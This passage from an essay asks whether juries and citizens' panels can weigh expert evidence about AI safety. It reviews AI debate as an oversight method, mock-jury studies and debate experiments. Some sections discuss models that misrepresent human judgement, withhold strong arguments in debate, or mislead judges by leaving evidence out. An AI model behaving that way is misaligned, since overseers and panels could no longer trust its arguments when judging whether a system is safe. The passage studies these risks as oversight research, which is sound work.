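- Playing well means giving correct answers most of the time.
- The agent will stay about as accurate in use, because the training continues.
- The few errors that remain can't cause a disaster.

The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues need some limit on the judges' systematic mistakes, such as a habit of believing whichever side sounds more confident. They are not worried about random mistakes, which should cancel out over many debates. They suggest measuring systematic mistakes in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but acknowledge that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They also do not know how small the systematic mistakes would have to be.

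An AI model imitating human judges would do most of the judging, so the developer would also have to show that the imitation was accurate and that the model was not deliberately misrepresenting human judgement. A judge who sees only the last small question in a debate could also miss a trick that spans several parts of the argument. For example, a debater might use "harmful" to mean "illegal" in one part and "likely to injure someone" in another.

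Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements, so their judges would decide only factual questions, as in a science court. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure, and say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Debate in training and debate before a panel

In training, the judge's verdicts are rewards that teach a model to be honest over a very large number of debates. The finished model can then answer questions without any debate. But a panel would hold only one or a few debates and act on the verdict.

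The result about how little a judge has to read carries over fairly well to panels. A panel could use a capable AI opponent with access to the whole record to find the one bad transcript in 1,000. The reassurance about random mistakes does not carry over. If judges are right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are random, the honest side will win about 6,000 of 10,000 debates, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy. But a panel with the same accuracy that decides only once has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Adding judges might help, but only if they don't share the same mistake.

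The guarantee for prover-estimator debate has the same limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the rewards favour correct answers on average, but say they have not proved that a judge can always tell which debater is right. A panel could still borrow the idea that a developer should lose if it offers a long argument and can't answer reasonable doubts about it. This fits safety cases, where the burden of proof falls on the developer.

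The two debaters also need to be about equally strong. In training this is easy, because both can be copies of the same model. At a hearing, the developer may have a better model than its opponent and will know more about the system. The panel could have two copies of the developer's model debate, but that would be risky if the model's honesty was in question. Buhl and colleagues worry that during training a model might withhold a strong argument to keep it from people. At a hearing, an opponent that did this would make a dangerous system look safe.

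Finally, a developer might present its use of debate in training as evidence that a model is safe. The panel would then have to judge whether the training had made the model honest and whether the model had held anything back. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to establish that a model has held nothing back, and their argument covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. Their hypothetical agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the company resets after each task. A panel approving a public release could not count on either precaution.

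## Can non-experts tell sound expert evidence from flawed?

Defenders of ordinary panels expect jurors to recognise bad science, at least once an opponent explains what is wrong with it. Advocates of deference expect jurors to miss the problem, or to judge the expert instead of the evidence. Debate between AI models also requires a judge who can recognise a flaw when a debater points to it. Psychologists have tested these expectations in mock trials with volunteer jurors. They measure jurors' sensitivity to flaws by comparing volunteers who hear sound evidence with others who hear the same evidence with a flaw added.

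### Which flaws jurors notice

In 2009 the psychologists McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez tested whether jurors recognise three common flaws in a scientific study. A developer's research on a medical chatbot could have the same flaws:

- There is no control group, so nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. The developer reports that patients felt better a week after using the chatbot, but never checked whether similar patients recovered without it.
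- There is a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The new chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers than the old one, but it also got easier questions.
- There is a risk of experimenter bias. The people grading the answers know which chatbot wrote each one and expect the new one to do better.

Of the flaws a study can have, mock jurors tend to notice only a missing control group. Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera drew this conclusion from earlier research in a 2019 article, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reported the same result from an experiment in which 223 people eligible for jury service read about a simulated child sexual abuse case. The defence's expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Participants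 rated the study lower when it had no control group than when it was sound, but a confound or a biased experimenter made no reliable difference to their ratings.

Kovera gives a gloomier account in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, where she includes missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise. But the 2010 result suggests that jurors do notice this flaw, at least when researchers ask them to rate the evidence.

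Control groups may be easier because more people have heard of them. Hans cites a survey in which 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group. At that rate, about five people on a typical jury of twelve could not do so.

Lay people also understand that a study of ten people is weaker than a study of a thousand. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave 180 lay people and 180 people with doctorates fictional criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that favoured the suspect. When the research had about 1,000 participants rather than about ten, lay people's average confidence in it rose from 53 to 68 out of 100 in one experiment and from 54 to 65 in another.

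Other signs of quality, such as preregistration, did not make lay people more confident in a study. Researchers who preregister a study record their plans in advance so that they can't quietly change them to suit the results. Lay people were also no more confident in a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, than in a single new study. People with doctorates did trust replications and meta-analyses more. Everyone had read a glossary of these terms and passed a comprehension check, so lay participants could understand what a replication was and still not trust it more.

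None of these features changed anyone's view of whether the suspect was guilty, even among people with doctorates. That may have been reasonable, since general research on memory is weak evidence of whether a suspect sold drugs. But recognising that a safety test is weak doesn't help a panel if it then votes as if the test were strong.

### When the testimony is hard to follow

Jurors who can't follow the evidence may rely on the expert's credentials instead. In a 1996 experiment, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a worker's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of the scientific testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. The better-qualified expert was more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex, but credentials made little difference when it was simpler, because jurors then relied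 mainly on its content.

This helps to explain why jurors in real trials can ask an engineer shrewd questions about a car crash and still be overawed by an expert in a harder case. It also gives a side with weak evidence and an eminent expert a reason to keep the testimony complicated. Interpretability claims are complicated even when the expert tries to be clear, so a panel would be especially likely to rely on the expert's credentials.

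The jurors in this experiment gave credentials more weight when the science was harder, which is also when the side with more money gains most from hiring a famous expert. Advocates of deference would not always object to jurors relying on credentials, but these jurors did so without first considering whether the credentials were relevant.

### Whether cross-examination helps

The US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. The Court argued that lawyers could further protect jurors from bad science by cross-examining the expert and calling an expert of their own. Kovera has spent much of her career testing whether these safeguards work.

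Kovera's results for cross-examination depend on the flaw. In a 1999 experiment, undergraduates judged a hostile workplace case, and some heard about research that did not properly measure what it was meant to. Cross-examination did not make them more sensitive to this flaw. In 2015, Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors recognise a missing control group, the flaw they were already most likely to notice.

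In a 2019 experiment, Chorn and Kovera made the flaw very plain. A psychologist had tested a student's intelligence, and in one version she admitted under cross-examination that her expectations might have made the result invalid. She had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. According to Palo Alto University, this kind of questioning did not help the 192 mock jurors tell good testing from bad. But an experiment of that size could have missed a modest benefit. Even if the jurors had been split into only two groups of 96, verdicts would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

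Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had better results with an adapted version of the PCB case. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six. One expert described a sound study of PCBs and cancer in rats. The opposing expert described a poor study, which had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in an unrealistic way and had not passed peer review. All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their pay and credentials, but only half also heard a lawyer question the opposing expert about the poor study's flaws.

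Jurors who heard about the flaws were more confident in the verdict that matched the sound study. Before deliberating, they rated the two experts almost equally credible, at 4.52 and 4.45 on a six-point scale. Afterwards, the rating of the expert with the sound study rose to 5.07 and the other expert's fell to 3.52. General scepticism about experts would have lowered both ratings. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the sound study. The others chose the opposite verdict or could not agree.

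The experiment also doesn't show whether jurors understood the flaws or simply believed the lawyer. Only the expert with the poor study faced questions about the science, so a juror who accepted whatever the lawyer implied would have reached the right answer. But when Kovera and her colleagues asked attorneys how they would cross-examine an expert, the attorneys questioned the validity of a good study as often as that of a flawed one. A developer's lawyer would attack a sound test showing that the company's chatbot was dangerous, and Salerno and colleagues did not test whether jurors would resist a misguided attack.

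Studies of firearms evidence, in which an examiner tries to match a bullet to a gun, have found mixed effects of cross-examination. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) found that it did not change verdicts. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that it made jurors less certain, and that reminding them how routinely courts admit such evidence did not restore their certainty. Lower certainty doesn't show that jurors can tell sound evidence from flawed, since cross-examination could make them less certain of both.

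### What an opposing expert adds

An opposing expert should be more help than a lawyer, because the expert can explain the flaw directly. Lora Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 by giving members of the public a written trial in which the defence's expert relied on either good or poor research. Some participants also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution, who in one version criticised the research methods.

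The opposing expert led to more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. Jurors had become sceptical of expert testimony in general. Hans notes that they saw some difference between the good and the poor research, but the opposing expert did not make them better at telling the two apart.

Research on fingerprints seems more encouraging. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, and others heard a prosecution expert link the defendant to a print. The defence then called nobody or called one of three rebuttal experts. The conviction rates appear in CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the forensic research centre that funded the work:

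| What the mock jurors heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Rebuttal: fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Rebuttal: this print is too poor to compare | 38% |
| Rebuttal: this print cannot be the defendant's | 32% |

The last rebuttal cancelled most of the effect of the fingerprint evidence. Three years later, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich found in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* that defence experts also reduced guilty verdicts in a case that relied on a firearms examiner.

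These results conflict less with Levett and Kovera's than they first appear to, because in each case verdicts moved towards the side that called the opposing expert. In the 2008 experiment that expert worked for the prosecution and convictions rose, while in the later ones the expert worked for the defence and convictions fell. But only Levett and Kovera varied the quality of the first expert's research, so only they could test whether jurors' doubts depended on it.

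Mitchell and Garrett would have needed a clear print as well as a poor one to test whether jurors were sensitive to the quality of the evidence. If an expert's testimony that the print was too poor to compare lowered convictions from 76 to 38 percent when the print was poor, but only to 70 percent when it was obviously clear, the jurors would be responding to the evidence. If convictions fell to 38 percent in both cases, the defence could benefit just as much from hiring an expert to say that a clear print was poor.

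The type of rebuttal still made a difference. An expert who has examined the print and ruled out the defendant gives jurors a new fact about the case, while one who explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective leaves them to work out how much that matters for this print. In the dispute over the night-time medical chatbot, Dr. Marsh would probably persuade more people by running hour-long conversations and finding dangerous answers than by explaining why two-minute tests are inadequate.

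Jurors' starting beliefs matter too. CSAFE says the public typically regards fingerprint experts as infallible. If jurors start with too much trust, losing some of it brings them closer to the truth, even if they can't tell a good comparison from a bad one. In Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich's study, defence experts likewise made jurors think firearms examination in general was less reliable. This loss of trust would be harmful where jurors had been right to trust the evidence.

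The fingerprint experiment also supports separating facts from values. Some participants thought acquitting a guilty person was worse than convicting an innocent one, and others thought the reverse. After an expert said the print was too poor to compare, the first group put the chance that the defendant had committed the robbery at 69 percent on average, and the second group put it at 55 percent. Which mistake people think is worse should affect how much proof they demand, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant did it. A panel member who is especially worried about banning a useful AI system might similarly underestimate the risk that it is dangerous.

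### Whether judges do better

Jurors would need these safeguards less if judges kept bad science out of the trial, but few federal judges studied science or technology. In Sophia Gatowski's 2001 survey of state trial judges, 91 percent agreed that they should screen scientific evidence, but only 52 percent thought their education had prepared them to do it.

Even the 52 percent may have been too confident. Very few of the judges understood error rates or falsifiability, two of the factors for judges to consider under *Daubert*. An error rate is how often a method gives the wrong answer. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. For example, the claim "The model is safe if people use it responsibly" is hardly falsifiable if the developer can call any harmful use irresponsible.

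Experiments with judges support this. Kovera and McAuliff gave Florida judges descriptions of a study that was either sound or flawed by a missing control group, a confound or possible experimenter bias. The judges admitted the sound and flawed versions at about the same rate, and very rarely mentioned the flaw when they explained their decisions. Jurors have sometimes noticed a missing control group, which these judges overlooked, but rating a study's quality is a different task from deciding whether to admit it. Chorn and Kovera found the same insensitivity among 111 judges who read about the intelligence test.

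Lawyers are supposed to alert judges to such problems. But when attorneys read the same descriptions as the Florida judges, 95 percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, and its quality made no difference. If lawyers object to nearly every study, their objections don't help a judge tell sound studies from flawed ones.

Jurors and judges may each rely on someone else to catch flaws in expert evidence. Chorn and Kovera cite evidence that mock jurors are less critical of a study when they encounter it in a trial, perhaps because they assume a judge has already checked it. The judge may have admitted it assuming that cross-examination would expose any problems. A citizens' panel could make a similar mistake by assuming that the organisers had checked the developer's test results.

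This supports Hans's argument that juries are no worse at science than the judges who would replace them, but it gives little reason for confidence that either can judge the quality of an AI evaluation.

### Evidence from algorithms

Few mock-trial researchers have studied evidence about AI, but some have studied evidence that algorithms produce. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) gave 569 mock jurors a case about an attempted robbery in which an examiner compared a bullet with the defendant's gun. In some versions, a machine-learning program also made the comparison and gave a score between 0 and 1. An expert who had helped develop the program then explained how it worked and its limits.

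The program did not detectably change how reliable or credible the mock jurors found the evidence. One reason is that they already trusted the human examiner so much that the ratings could hardly rise. About 89 percent gave the examiner's comparison one of the top two ratings for reliability, whatever else they had read. The examiner's conclusion did affect their verdicts, with 62 percent voting to convict when the examiner said the bullet matched the gun, compared with 5 percent when the examiner ruled out a match.

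The mock jurors were more likely to find the program's expert credible than to say they understood the program. Of the 259 people who read about it, 97 percent found the expert moderately or extremely credible, but 61 percent put their understanding of the program in the top two of five levels, compared with 81 percent for the examiner's own method. Rogers and Vanderplas did not show any jurors a badly designed program, so their experiment doesn't show whether jurors would have noticed one.

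In a 2018 experiment, jurors were given results from a program that measures how strongly two fingerprints match. Some were told that the similarity was 10 times more likely if the prints came from the same person than if they came from different people, and others that it was up to 100,000 times more likely. The jurors' estimates of the chance that the print was the defendant's did not differ significantly across these groups. People who respond similarly to such different numbers may also struggle with the very small risks in a safety case.

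### What mock trials leave out

A mock trial is much shorter than a real one, and its verdict affects nobody. Rogers and Vanderplas's participants worked online and typically took about 18 minutes, while a trial over a commercial product can last weeks. Many participants in other experiments were students. This may matter little, since a review cited in *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* found negligible differences between students and other members of the public.

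Most mock jurors also decide without deliberating. The same article cites research in which at most 15 percent of jurors changed their minds during deliberation, or about two people on a jury of twelve. Two changed votes could alter the outcome on a closely divided jury, but deliberation is unlikely to correct the verdict if no juror has noticed the flaw.

The lack of consequences is harder to dismiss. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* uses the term "consequentiality conundrum" for the problem that participants in even the most realistic simulation know that nobody will go to prison. Real jurors probably try harder, which should help those who know what a control group is but might miss its absence when reading quickly, though it won't help those who have never heard of a confound.

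Some of the differences make mock jurors look better than real ones. A short summary puts the flaw within a few paragraphs of the conclusion it undermines, whereas a real jury might hear about it on the third day of testimony, between arguments about other issues. Other differences make mock jurors look worse. Unlike the jurors in Tucson, most of them can't ask the expert questions. But a juror has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and nobody on the jury may suspect that the new chatbot got the easier questions.

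## Whether hearing both sides leads non-expert judges to the truth

Mock-trial studies mostly measure whether jurors react to a flaw in the evidence, while debate experiments measure how often judges pick the right answer. In a debate experiment, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question with a known answer, and a lay judge decides between them. The debaters were people in the early experiments and have mostly been AI models since.

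Some researchers compare the count with that for judges who get no help. Others compare it with that for judges in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50 percent of the time.

### Two experiments in which debate did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The stories were about 5,000 words long, and the workers had only 90 seconds with each. They saw either the story alone or the story and short extracts that writers had picked to support each answer, with or without the writers' arguments. Workers did best with the extracts and no arguments, and worst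 with the story alone.

So pointing workers to the relevant passages helped, but adding arguments about those passages did not. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose their answer, and half of them were defending a wrong one. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had not replied to each other, which might have been the problem. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. The judges answered 74.8 percent of the questions correctly without any arguments and 72.2 percent with arguments and counter-arguments. The small drop could easily be chance, but the arguments showed no sign of helping.

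These judges could look for the answer themselves, if only briefly. A panel that hears evidence about an AI system often can't.

### When only the debaters could read the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. The debaters had the full text and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as debater and consultant. The judges' accuracy was:

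| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, judges came fairly close to 92.5 percent accuracy, the highest Michael and colleagues thought possible given that some questions were ambiguous. The judges had seen, on average, only 3.5 percent of the story.

The opponent mattered because a dishonest consultant could keep quiet about passages that hurt their case. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had not got the key evidence from the consultant. An opposing debater can supply that evidence, but only if they notice it. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed or misused something important in the story. The defence lawyers in Richard Lempert's asbestos trial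 failed the jury in much the same way.

Debate made no clear difference to judges' accuracy with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from this how convincingly current models would argue for wrong answers.

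Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better debates from AI models. Their debater wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges, who again could not see the story, were right 60 percent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 percent after a consultancy, and 88 percent after a debate. Khan and colleagues expected people with the whole story to get at least 89 percent, so debate closed nearly all the gap.

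The judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. After a debate, they were at least 75 percent confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. But judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate, which is a little discouraging for procedures like Arizona's that rely on jurors' questions.

Khan and colleagues then used AI judges to test the effect of more persuasive advisers. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is encouraging for debate, because it suggests that a skilled opponent can help the judge benefit from the other side's skill.

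### Why the hidden text matters

A judge who can't see a story lacks facts, but has no trouble understanding them. Suppose one debater says the captain died in the crash, and the other quotes a sentence in which the captain eats breakfast the next morning. The judge now knows as much about the point as either debater does. Some disputes about AI systems are like this, such as whether a medical chatbot gave a dangerous answer in any of its tests. But a judge could read the whole file and still not know whether two-minute tests predict what happens after an hour, because no quotation can settle that.

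Much of the judges' accuracy also came from the genuine extracts. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story that the judge could not detect as false. Compared with seeing both arguments and extracts, AI judges were less accurate with only the arguments and more accurate with only the extracts. Parrish and colleagues' workers had also done best with extracts and no arguments.

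Access to the text can't explain the whole benefit, because the consultants could quote from it too. But in a consultancy, no one had a reason to quote the passages that supported the other answer. An opposing advocate may provide those passages without taking part in a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI judge heard a debate, a single consultant, or two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5 percent of the time after a debate, 82.2 percent after two consultants, and 73.5 percent after one. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7, 62.0 and 56.7 percent. Most of the gain over a single consultant came from hearing a case for each side rather than from the exchange between them.

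### Claims on which people already have opinions

People have strong feelings about AI that they don't have about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, so a panel's members may have made up their minds before they hear any evidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose a divisive subject. Half of their 68 judges accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

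Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant for three rounds, and then gave a verdict again. The researchers supplied the AI advisers with sources to cite. They collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with these results:

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
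| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Judges with mainstream views who heard a debate were 15.2 points more accurate than those who heard a consultant. Among sceptical judges the difference was smaller, because consultancy seemed to help them as well. It was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

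Debate helped most by keeping judges from being talked out of a correct answer. When a judge started out right and a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge switched to it about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9 percent of consultancies ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

Debate was less effective at correcting mistakes that judges held confidently. Judges who began with a wrong answer and less than 40 percent confidence in it switched to the right one in 61.5 percent of debates. Those who began at least 70 percent confident in a wrong answer switched in only a third. A panel member who arrives certain that AI is harmless or deadly may be just as hard to persuade.

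The judges' confidence was also less reliable than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always saying "50 percent" gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than if they had said "50 percent" every time, and 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse.

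Three in ten verdicts were still wrong after a debate. The share was higher in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and did not improve after consultancy.

### An adviser who is usually right

Judges can easily do better than a consultant who is wrong half the time. But real experts and good AI models are usually right, so a judge can do quite well by accepting what they say. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better than they would by accepting the advice.

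Researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could discuss each question with an AI model. They knew the model was usually right, but not which of its answers were wrong. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it.

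Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. But the model was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Those who read arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time and the others were right 69 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong. But it also made people move less towards the model's answer overall, and Recchia and colleagues found no evidence that it made them better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This looks more like general scepticism than sensitivity to whether the model was right. A panel might still want some extra scepticism if approving a dangerous system would be much worse than delaying a safe one.

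The transcripts are somewhat more encouraging. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had little to do. But in 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by approaching the question from several directions, or did both. People can sometimes expose a bad answer on a subject they know nothing about, though most participants failed to.

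Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works for a general knowledge quiz, but a panel that knows none of the answers can't use it to supervise an adviser.

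In another experiment, participants read a model's long answers and checked them by searching online. Some also had the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, may explain this, since people who search for support for an answer can usually find some. The result casts some doubt on Elizabeth Anderson's view that ordinary people with internet access can usually work out which scientists to trust, although checking an answer differs from checking a person's record. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple procedures and that better ones may work.

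### Detective stories

Liu and colleagues used detective stories in an experiment published in October 2026. Each of 369 people read one debate about a story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. These judges had not read the story, but the AI debaters had, and the debaters had been told not to invent facts. The study found that persuasive tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

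The judges did badly even in the debates with no added persuasion, where they were right about 51 percent of the time. Across the whole experiment, they were right about 52 percent of the time. Judges who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues made the stories hard on purpose by casting as the innocent suspect the character whom earlier readers had most often wrongly suspected. They also had no group of judges who decided without a debate, so the result doesn't show that debate was useless, and judges might have done even worse without it. It does show that lay judges can hear two AI models argue from a shared set of facts and still do no better than chance.

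Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues consider this a substantial effect of speaking order. If they are right, speaking order could matter more than stylistic tricks, and the outcome of a hearing on an AI system could depend on whether the developer or its critic spoke first.

However, the gap could instead reflect differences in how difficult the stories were. There were only four, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two in which it spoke first may have been easier. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

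The researchers analysed written explanations from 242 judges. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77 percent were right, compared with 46 percent of the others, who relied on such things as a suspect's opportunity or behaviour.

Relying on physical evidence helped judges in some stories but not in others. In a story about a stolen necklace, the marks of pointed heels in a carpet identified the thief. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85 percent of the time, while the others, many of whom were distracted by a colonel's large pockets, were right only 25 percent of the time. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, at 63 percent against 76 percent. In the two hardest stories, almost nobody mentioned physical evidence. It helped when it pointed to the culprit, but a judge can't always tell in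 advance whether it will. Telling every panel to concentrate on physical evidence, or on its nearest equivalent in a safety case, such as logs and transcripts, may therefore not always help.

### What a judge needs in order to benefit

Experiments with AI judges can't show how people would behave, but researchers can run thousands of them and look for what separates the successes from the failures. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this with programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and in a debate a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was right.

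In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic improved the judge's performance by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of these gains fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. For example, one proposed program was supposed to refuse impossible requests, but its test for them was too weak. Without a critic, the judge ran a few easy checks and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with an input of three, the smallest possible total was five, so the program should refuse a request for a total of three. The judge worked through that case, saw the critic was right, and rejected the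 program.

In one of the unsuccessful pairs, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection after writing out a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero. This judge also checked answers itself less often when a critic was present, doing so in 31 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 82 percent without a critic.

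Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes this as a threshold of ability that a judge must pass before debate helps. Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019 that people face such a threshold too. Five pairs of models are too few to establish where the threshold lies, and the tasks had answers that a computer could check. But a jury could plausibly fail in the same way. If jurors were told that a new chatbot was tested on easier questions than the old one, a capable juror would compare the two sets of questions, while a less capable one might only note that the experts disagreed.

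Longer debates did not help. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's first, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. If people judge similarly, a panel that has one good objection and the means to check it may gain little from further argument.

Debate also works poorly when the judge is much weaker than the debaters and the question is very hard. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on expert-level exam questions. The judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1 percent of the time when the advisers could change their minds and worked together to find exactly where they disagreed. Courts could ask opposing experts to do the same. But the method assumes that the advisers are honest, and once they agree,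 the judge mostly defers to them instead of judging the question.

### How a safety decision differs

In all the experiments with human judges, one answer was right and the researchers knew which, but a real panel may have to choose between two experts who are both wrong, or decide a question that nobody has tested. The experiments are also a poor guide to how often a panel's warnings would be correct, because wrong answers were far more common in the experiments than dangerous systems might be in practice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that a panel correctly judges 84 percent of the dangerous systems and 84 percent of the safe ones. It would stop 42 of the 50 dangerous systems but also 152 of the 950 safe ones, so only about one in five of the systems it stopped would be dangerous.

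The texts were also short, and most of them contained the answer. A 5,000-word story includes everything there is to know about its characters, so a debater with the right answer can nearly always find a sentence to support it. A developer's file may contain thousands of transcripts and still lack the most important fact, which is how the system will behave once the public is using it.

Finally, nobody in these experiments had a product to sell. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to argue for, gave both debaters the same text, and generally used the same model for both when the debaters were AI. They also screened the judges in the experiments with hidden stories. Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of the 30 people they recruited, while a court can't dismiss jurors for being bad at weighing arguments.

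A developer, by contrast, decides which tests to run and may decide which results anyone else can see. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants fooled judges largely by leaving things out, and a debater could stop them only because the debater had read the whole story. If a developer's critics can see only what the developer chooses to release, a panel that hears both sides may be little better protected than a judge who hears a single consultant.

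## Whether a group judges better than one person

The debate experiments mostly measured one judge at a time, but juries and citizens' panels decide as groups. A group can judge better than its members would alone if their mistakes cancel out, or if one of them knows something the others don't. It can also do worse than its best member if a confident majority talks that person out of the right answer.

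### Condorcet's arithmetic

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, set out the case for groups in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50 percent, and that their votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the group becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent.

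Suppose each judge is right 60 percent of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. The majority is right about 75 percent of the time with eleven judges and about 98 percent with 101.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven will be right about 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent. Adding members therefore makes a panel less accurate on questions that most people get wrong.

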